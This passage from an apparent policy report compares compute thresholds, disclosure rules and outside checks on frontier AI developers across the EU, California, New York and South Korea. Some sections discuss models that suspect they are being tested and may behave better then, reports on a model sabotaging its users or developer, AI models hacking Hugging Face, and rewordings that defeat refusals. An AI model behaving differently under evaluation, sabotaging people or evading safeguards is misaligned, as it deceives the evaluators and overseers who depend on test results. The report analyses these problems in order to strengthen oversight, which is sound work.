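| End of later training | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | None |

This model would fall well below the threshold in the American laws if they counted only pre-training. With later training included, it exceeds the threshold by only 6%. The Commission accepts any estimate accurate to within 30%, so the true total could be anywhere between about 7.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.38 × 10²⁶. California's law does not mention a margin of error, so a developer this close to the threshold would be wise to assume that it is covered.

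### What each law counts

The table sets out the four laws' tests. California's come from AGORA's copy of SB 53. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, quotes the same compute definition from New York's RAISE Act, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives the act's revenue test. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, describes South Korea's final decree.

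| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Revenue test | What counts towards the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ | None | Computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ | None | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data |
| California | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
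| New York | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | As in California |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ or more, plus two other conditions | None for the safety duties | In draft rules, all training-related computation that substantially improved the model |

How a rule treats synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, could decide whether a model near the compute threshold is covered. The Commission counts the computation used to generate the data, including any samples the developer discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. If 10²⁵ of the later FLOP in the example were used to generate it, the developer could argue that its total under SB 53 was only 9.6 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold.

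The Commission's count of training compute leaves out evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments that taught the staff something but did not feed into the model. It counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by training with lower-precision arithmetic. SB 53 closes a similar gap by counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

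A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the first version of New York's law covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered smaller models that a developer had "distilled" from such a model, meaning trained on its outputs or knowledge, if the computing cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model. That definition has no distillation clause, so New York dropped the only provision in the four laws aimed specifically at distilled models.

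To qualify under South Korea's rules, a model must pass the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced AI technology, and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that only "a very limited set" of models would qualify. In January 2026 the ministry believed that none did, although outside estimates already put xAI's largest models well above the compute threshold. Either the ministry did not accept those estimates or the models failed at least one of the other two conditions.

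### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The newest of these models date from mid-2025, so the real number is higher by now. Epoch estimates that only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

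No comparable count exists for late 2026, but Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. It projected more than 200 by 2030 and concluded that any regulator using a fixed threshold would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

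The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises quickly because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. A threshold that covers two or three companies when legislators debate it can cover dozens of models, many of them unremarkable, soon after it takes effect.

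It is also getting harder for outsiders to track training compute. The largest training run Epoch knows of is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, a model from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Bigger runs have very likely happened since, but most leading developers don't publish the numbers. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Three of those are for Chinese models whose developers published the sizes of the model and its training data, and none is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers can easily measure their own compute, but it is hard for anyone else to check unless the law requires developers to disclose it.

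### How well compute predicts capability

When a developer does not disclose a model's training compute, Epoch often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on models from 2024 and earlier whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Training compute predicts benchmark scores well enough to distinguish a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP from one trained with 10²⁶, but not to sort models near a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which puts it below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would be above it. DeepSeek-V2, another Chinese model, scored as though it had been trained with 4.6 times as much compute as it was. These benchmarks mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning, so the link between compute and danger is probably even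 weaker.

Recent models weaken the link between training compute and capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 took less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 exceeds California's compute threshold only if OpenAI used a great deal of compute in later training.

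Efficiency gains have the same effect. If the developer in the worked example learned to match its current model's performance with a third of the compute, its next model would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would fall outside three of the four laws.

Distillation can produce a model that falls below all the thresholds for advanced models. Suppose the developer uses its large model to write 5 trillion tokens of text and trains a model a tenth of the size on them. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10²⁴ more, which the Commission would count if the data stayed private. The total of 5.2 × 10²⁴ is about half the EU's systemic-risk threshold, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the large model. The small model would normally be weaker than the large one, but it could still be good at the particular capability that worries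 a government.

The four laws also set no threshold for the computation a model uses when it runs. A model that works on a problem for an hour, or tries a thousand solutions and keeps the best, can do things that the same model cannot do in one quick answer. Epoch excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 from its benchmark method for this reason. A developer can also make a model more capable after release by letting it run longer, without increasing its training compute.

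*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds a "blunt" obligation and argues for "performance-based oversight" instead. Thresholds are blunt, but they only decide which developers have to test their models and report, and a crude filter can do that if it errs on the side of including too many. Officials may hear nothing about a dangerous model that is wrongly excluded, which is worse than giving a rich company unnecessary paperwork for a harmless one. This argument favours the EU's lower threshold over California's.

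### Capability, revenue and risk

Governments could instead cover models based on what they can do. The American executive order of June 2026 does this with a classified test of cyber skills, and the Five Eyes ministers have been looking for characteristics that would justify closer scrutiny. A capability test would catch an efficient or distilled model that fell below a compute threshold. It would also let a government exempt a huge model that turned out to be mediocre.

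A capability test gives less warning than a planned compute total because nobody can run it until a version of the model exists. The score depends on the testers' methods and on whether the model detects that it is being tested, and the developer has a clear incentive to get a result just below the threshold. The American test also covers only hacking, so it could miss a model that is poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen.

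Revenue is a much simpler test because accountants already check it. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company does not escape the heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York's revenue test replaced one based on compute and narrowed the group of "large" developers. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would count as small. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales jump in January would not face the heavier duties until the following year.

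A test based on risk comes closest to what governments care about, but it is circular. Under South Korea's third condition, a developer must know whether its model poses a widespread risk to know whether it has to assess that risk. A developer can therefore avoid filing by underestimating the risk of its own model.

The EU has the best combination of the four. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. A provider can challenge the classification. The Commission can also designate a model using other criteria, such as its size, its training data and the kinds of input it handles. It can do this even if nobody has notified it of the model,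 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU can therefore cover an efficient model below the compute threshold, provided that officials notice it.

The weakness of the EU's definition is that it compares models with one another. A model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, when it may be far behind the most advanced models. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would deal with this better, but governments would have to agree on the list and on how to test for each ability.

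### Open-weight models

The compute thresholds apply to both open-weight and closed models. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, so a developer must produce the same report whether it publishes the weights or sells access.

It is harder to decide who should be covered when somebody else changes the model. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in the EU only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the worked example, that is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as all of pre-training. The rule sensibly protects businesses that adapt a model for customer service. But removing a model's refusals, which probably increases the danger more than any other change, takes almost no compute, so a company that does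 it does not become a provider.

South Korea's draft rules have the opposite fault. A company whose "substantial modification" takes a model over the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold assumes all the safety duties. Fairly modest fine-tuning could push a base model at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP past that threshold, and the company that fine-tuned it would have to account for training it never saw. BSA (2026), a software lobby whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that this puts the burden on "the party with the least information about how an AI was built" and wants the modifying company to answer only for its own changes. That is fair, but under BSA's proposal the original developer would still have no safety duties, because its model was below the threshold, so nobody would assess the whole model.

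### Developers outside the allied countries

As written, the laws cover foreign developers. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

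South Korea requires a foreign company with no local office to appoint a representative if it has total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million), or more than a million daily users in the country. A company that has been fined for disobeying a corrective order must also appoint one.

These tests work for a company like OpenAI or ByteDance, which runs a paid service, but work badly for a small foreign developer that only publishes its model's weights, because people who download the model and run it themselves may never be counted in the developer's user numbers or revenue. If the developer also trains efficiently, its model may take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V2 took about a hundredth of that. Such a developer could unintentionally avoid the Californian, New York and South Korean laws completely. The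 Commission could designate its model, but would struggle to enforce any duties against a company with no European staff or assets.

Governments can also test the model themselves, since they can download the weights like anyone else, without the developer's permission. Testing would show them what the model can do, but not how the developer trained it or what went wrong during training.

### What evidence would settle the choice

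By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria all favour a test based on compute, at least if developers disclose how much they use. The list does not include how well a definition identifies dangerous models, although the department must also take account of the scientific literature. In South Korea, a working group that the ministry set up in March 2026 is expected to consider whether compute is still an appropriate test, according to BSA, a member of the group.

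Nobody has published a study of how well compute thresholds identify dangerous models. Such a study would test a few dozen recent models with known training compute for dangerous abilities, giving each the same tools and the same amount of computation at the time of use. It would then count the dangerous models below each threshold and the harmless ones above it. If almost no dangerous models fell below 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold would be an adequate filter. If dangerous distilled models often fell below it, governments would also need a capability test.

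Governments should check that a capability test is reliable before they attach legal duties to it. Two teams could test the same models separately, and if they often disagreed about which models crossed the threshold, companies would have good reason to contest the results in court. AISI could also measure how long open-weight models take to match the dangerous abilities of closed ones. A two-year lag would give governments time to prepare for abilities first seen in closed models, but a lag of a few months would make it much more urgent to cover open-weight developers directly.

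The EU's AI Office is in the best position to do the main study. It can demand training compute figures from every provider, and it receives evaluation results for the most capable models from companies that signed its code of practice. It could publish how the two relate without naming any models.

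## What should be public and what only governments should see

The AI Office could do such a study only because developers send it information that they do not publish. The existing arrangements differ a lot in how much everyone else gets to see. This table shows who receives each kind of information:

| Information | OECD form | SB 53 | EU code | US federal arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Nobody | Nobody | Officials, on request | Nobody, as far as is known |
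| Test methods | The public, in general terms | The public, in the safety plan | AI Office, in full | Agencies and participating companies |
| Test results | The public, if the company chooses | The public, in summary | AI Office, in full; sometimes a public summary | Agencies that test the model |
| Safeguards | The public, in general terms | The public, in the safety plan | AI Office, in full; sometimes a public summary | The company's auditor and board committee |
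| Incidents | Nobody | Office of Emergency Services; the public gets anonymised yearly information | AI Office and some national authorities | Nobody, as far as is known |

The last column combines the Joint Commitment with the early-access framework, which the White House has kept secret, so it may be incomplete.

The OECD publishes every answer on its form, which has no confidential section, so a company will leave out anything it does not want a competitor to read. The EU code gives officials access to nearly everything but makes little public. None of the four arrangements makes total training compute public.

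### Redactions and public records

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) allows a developer to redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. It does not have to send the full version to anyone. The Attorney General could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that the developer had removed too much.

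Californians can normally request records from state agencies, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use, and reports from the safety staff it protects as whistleblowers. The legislature's stated reason is that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Foreign governments are not on that list, so Britain and Japan cannot count on seeing a report about a model their citizens use.

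The public may not learn much from the state's anonymised annual incident summaries. Few companies are large frontier developers, so a summary covering one or two incidents will either be very vague or make the company easy to guess.

The EU code has stricter rules for what officials receive. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security law requires redactions. An American company could therefore have grounds to leave out results from the US government's classified cyber tests. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cited Articles 53(7) and 78 of the AI Act as the safeguards for confidential information. Europeans can request documents that the Commission holds, but the Commission can refuse if publication would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public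 interest justifies publication.

The code's rules on public disclosure are much looser. A signatory must publish summaries of its safety framework and model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published. The summary of a model report must still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. If the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, the company need not publish a summary of the report. Unlike SB 53, the code does not require a company to explain what it removed.

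The code's separate documentation form, which includes training compute, is also confidential by default. Companies that build on a model should get the part of the documentation meant for them within 14 days of asking, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but the code recommends, and does not require, publishing it.

### What developers publish by choice

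The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of what AI companies disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute used in its final training run. Of the indicators, 34 cover data, compute and other inputs, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

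Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could respond to their scores before publication.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above the 37 of 2023. The score fell partly because the test was harder, as the researchers introduced 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four were below average. But seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 did worse, and some had stopped disclosing things they used to. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gave its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming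 its computing provider. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

The next table gives the results for nine well-known developers. The percentages are the share of indicators on each subject that the company satisfied.

| Developer | Total score | Compute | Risks | Safeguards built into the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
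| Google | 41 | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Amazon | 39 | 11% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI | 14 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more than the other developers about risks and safeguards, but nothing that counted about compute. Commercial secrecy is a likelier explanation than fear of helping attackers, because an attacker can do more with a description of a safeguard than with a count of operations. Only IBM, which scored 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses and scored 72, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute.

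The researchers gathered this information in mid-2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could fine anyone over a general-purpose model. Disclosure about risks has probably improved since then. Disclosure about compute is less likely to have improved, because neither law requires companies to publish compute figures. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared 24 pairs of successive language model releases and counted 38 cases where the newer model's documents no longer met a disclosure requirement that the older model's had met, compared with 28 gains. For compute, there were ten losses and six gains. Even OLMo, a model family known for its openness, lost credit for its training compute between versions 2 and 3, although its total score did not change.

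### The case for publication

Published information is useful to people who have no official right to ask for it. The Midas Project compared two public documents and, on that basis, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Epoch AI's better estimates of training compute rely on model and dataset sizes that developers have published.

Customers can use the information too, and some probably insist on it. In the Index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. But the sample is small, and one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39.

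Publicity can also lead companies to disclose more. After the Index's researchers sent out draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. Some of that increase came only from correcting things the researchers had missed, but some companies also released new information, such as how they protect their models from theft.

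Other governments may gain the most from publication, because if a developer publishes nothing, most of them have to rely on what its sales team tells them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many of these governments to want confidence that a model has undergone appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment.

### The case for confidentiality

A full EU model report would be very useful to an attacker because it must describe the limitations of every safety measure and explain how testers got the model to perform at its best. Competitors would want it too, since it outlines the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. If companies had to publish all this, they would probably write much vaguer reports.

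The Index offers some support for this argument from candour. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help to sell a model, whereas reporting risks could invite lawsuits. A confidential report avoids some of that legal risk. But the AI Office can fine a company over what it reads, so companies may be almost as guarded with officials as with the public.

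Companies also use confidentiality more broadly than these arguments justify. Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary and withholding it protected its competitive advantages. Some security concerns are manageable. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, publicly describe how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think this much detail does little or no harm to security.

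### A total for training compute

Google has given the most detailed argument for keeping training compute secret. It told the Index's researchers that disclosing the number of FLOP, along with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could reveal trade secrets and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its approach.

This is a reasonable argument against publishing all of those things together, but the total reveals much less by itself. A pre-training total of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could come from training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. If the total includes later training, even more combinations are possible. A competitor might infer from a surprisingly low total that the developer had found a more efficient method, but would not learn what the method was.

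Meta published the total training compute for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. For Llama 4, it disclosed 7.38 million hours of pre-training on H100 chips, which comes to roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed. Neither number seems likely to help anyone attack a model.

Developers should publish the total compute used to train a model when they release it. The benefit to the public would be modest but practical, because anyone could check whether the model exceeded a legal threshold, and governments without a regulator could tell which models deserved a closer look. Developers could round the figure, since the Commission already accepts approximations. The breakdown by stage of training and the details of the data are more sensitive and could go only to officials.

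### A detailed biological-risk evaluation

A developer might test whether its model can help a beginner produce a dangerous virus. The full evaluation would include the tasks, the model's answers, the experts' scores and the methods testers used to get past the model's refusals. The correct answers could be dangerous in themselves, and an attacker would learn from the wrong ones which steps to research elsewhere. Publishing only the questions is safer, but would still spoil the test.

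The Index is a poor guide here. Only IBM satisfied its indicator for reproducible risk tests, which requires a company to publish its code and prompts. IBM's published tests covered subjects such as violence and discrimination in a fairly small model. A frontier developer that sensibly keeps its test questions about viruses secret would lose a point, so a perfect score should not be the goal for every company.

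A developer could still publish a useful summary of which threat it tested for, who took part, how people with the model performed compared with people without it, and how uncertain the result was. It should also disclose whether the model reached the company's own danger threshold and what the company did as a result. Anthropic's 2025 announcement about Claude Opus 4 and weapons gave the public an important warning without giving instructions. It may have shown attackers which model to try, but they could have guessed that from the model's general ability.

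Someone outside the company should still read the full evaluation. The EU code provides for this by giving the AI Office all the relevant results and some of the model's answers. Under California's SB 53, the developer publishes a summary and sends the state only summaries of its internal-use assessments, so it can keep the full evaluation from everyone outside the company.

### Publishing a summary and filing the full report

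For biological risks, it is best to give officials a full report and the public a summary. The EU has better rules for the full report, and California has better rules for the summary. A government could combine them by requiring developers to file an unredacted report with officials, publish a summary for every new frontier model, and explain anything significant they remove from the public version. Most large developers already have to prepare both documents, so the extra cost would be small.

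The public summary could mislead people even if every sentence in it were true. A company could report that its model refused 97% of dangerous requests and leave out that a simple rewording defeated the safeguard. Officials who have both the summary and the full version could catch this. Each year, the AI Office could compare a sample of summaries with the full versions and publish how many omitted something important, without revealing what was omitted.

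An experiment would give better evidence. One group of cleared experts would read only the summaries of, say, twenty model reports, and another would read the full versions. Both would judge whether each model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were adequate. If the two groups mostly agreed, the summaries would be good enough for the public and for governments that cannot see the full reports. If the summary readers were consistently more reassured, companies would need to publish more.

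After a serious incident, governments should also review what was published and what only officials saw. If the full report contained a warning that the public summary left out, the summary needed more detail. If officials had the warning and did nothing, the regulator was at fault, though a more detailed summary might have let someone else raise the alarm. Investigators could also check whether attackers had used anything from the summary. If they had, that would be a good reason to shorten the next one.

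## Whether disclosures can be trusted without outside checks

Even the full report that a developer files with officials is the company's own account of its model. California and the EU can fine a company for false statements, so the report has some value as evidence. But a reader who cannot repeat the tests has to trust that the company ran the right ones, scored them properly and did not leave out embarrassing results.

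Statements that are true but nearly useless, and ordinary mistakes, are probably both bigger problems than outright lies. In its system card for two 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says only that their training data came from the public internet, partners, users, and the company's trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this a score of zero for disclosing how OpenAI acquires data. Companies also have less reason to look for mistakes that make a model seem safe.

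### What an outside reader found in two risk reports

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has caught at least one mistake in a developer's disclosure. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on an internal survey about using the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse for the survey to show much about the overall risk.

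METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The mistake was harmless this time, but a reader without METR's access could not have found it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a more worrying case. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

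In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible because its best estimate was below two, but the statement left readers more confident than the company was.

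### Scoring companies against their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that signed the Biden White House's commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

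The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13%. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores it describes fit 17%.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero. Most of the commitments did not require public evidence.

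Some of the high scores are equally misleading. The average for watermarking and similar ways to identify AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because half the companies made no such models and passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have tested its models just as much without them. The study is also dated, because the companies have replaced the models it covered and several laws now require some of what was then voluntary.

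The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more current. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The institute sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and five of them answered. These are the overall grades and three of the six areas:

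| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in these grades mean little, because the reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute also campaigns for much stricter regulation, although it left the grading to the panel. The large gaps, particularly between the top three companies and the bottom three, are harder to dismiss.

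The Index shares the earlier study's basic weakness. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A company that described its tests well but ran them badly could therefore get a good grade.

Companies can also change their promises. The reviewers called the leading developers' retreat from their pause pledges a "moving goalpost", and some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement. A company that rewrites a promise before breaking it can appear to have complied, so a good study has to compare its conduct with both the old and new wording.

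### Late, missing and revised reports

A system card is most useful on the day people start using the model, and developers have not always published one by then. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained that it considered the first version experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier.

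OpenAI's explanation for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 was reasonable if the model really added no new danger, but outsiders would have looked for evidence of that in the card. Google's explanation that its model was "experimental" was weaker, because the public could already use it. Calling a public release "experimental" would probably not exempt a developer from California's law, which now requires a report at release for models above its compute threshold.

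Reports also change after publication. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer. In an earlier exercise, METR (2025) obtained extra evidence from Anthropic by questioning the arguments in its drafts, and both sides revised their documents several times. Such revisions are a good sign, as long as the company dates each version and keeps the old ones online. Otherwise a critic may quote a sentence that no longer exists, or a company may quietly remove a claim that turned out to be wrong.

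### Models that suspect a test

Test results can be misleading even when a company is honest and uses an outside evaluator. A model may behave better when its inputs look like a test. The results would then accurately describe its behavior during testing, but not its behavior in ordinary use.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Anthropic has said that the model voices such suspicions more often than its other recent models, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

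A model can note that a task looks artificial and then do it in the ordinary way, so the 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in those cases or was hiding something. Nor does it show how well the model can tell a test from real work, which depends on how often the model has the same suspicion when a customer is using it. If that rate is also about 96%, the tests may represent real use fairly well. If it is 2%, the model can usually tell the difference, and good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence.

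The figure does show how little of the evidence is free from this doubt. Suppose testers put a model through *n* cases that fairly represent real use, and it behaves well in all of them. The highest rate of misbehaviour, *p*, that they cannot rule out with 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 1,000 clean cases, *p* is about 0.3%. But if in 960 of them the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, only the other 40 show how it behaves without mentioning a test, and *p* rises to about 7%. Even that may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without writing so.

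Testers can try to determine whether a model behaves differently when tested by making their tests more realistic, comparing the results with logs of real use, or examining the model's internal activity for signs that it detects a test. The last method is promising but immature. All three are much easier for testers with access to the company's systems than for those who can only send the model questions.

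Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. The others are that a model can do serious harm inside the company before release, and that safety often depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face hack supports it, because testing a finished model just before release could not have caught an attack that happened earlier in development.

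### Ways of checking a developer's claims

Governments and companies have tried several kinds of outside check, and they differ most in what happens when the evaluator finds something bad:

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the evaluator may see | Who can delay or redact publication | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests | British taxpayers | Models the company agrees to share | The company can limit what it shares | The company can ignore it |
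| Auditors under the Joint Commitment | The company | The company's safety controls | The company, which has not promised to publish anything | The board committee should make sure the company responds |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, which takes no fee | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Anthropic, in narrow categories and without a veto | METR can publish it |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | METR takes no fee; the others' terms may differ | Systems and staff within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | The assessors can publish it |
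| EU inspections | Taxpayers | Documents, weights, source code and internal machines | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | Orders, fines, or removal from the market |

### Government testing by consent

AISI's tests have been useful despite having no legal force. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But the developer decides which version to share and how long AISI has to test it, and a third party can interrupt AISI's access, as happened for 17 days in the autumn.

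Outside evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes, among its past evaluations, tests of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family that METR ran without company involvement.

### Auditors the developer chooses

A private auditor, such as those the Joint Commitment companies are due to hire this month, can start quickly and may see commercial secrets that a company would not give a rival or a foreign government. But auditors know that a company can replace them if they are too critical.

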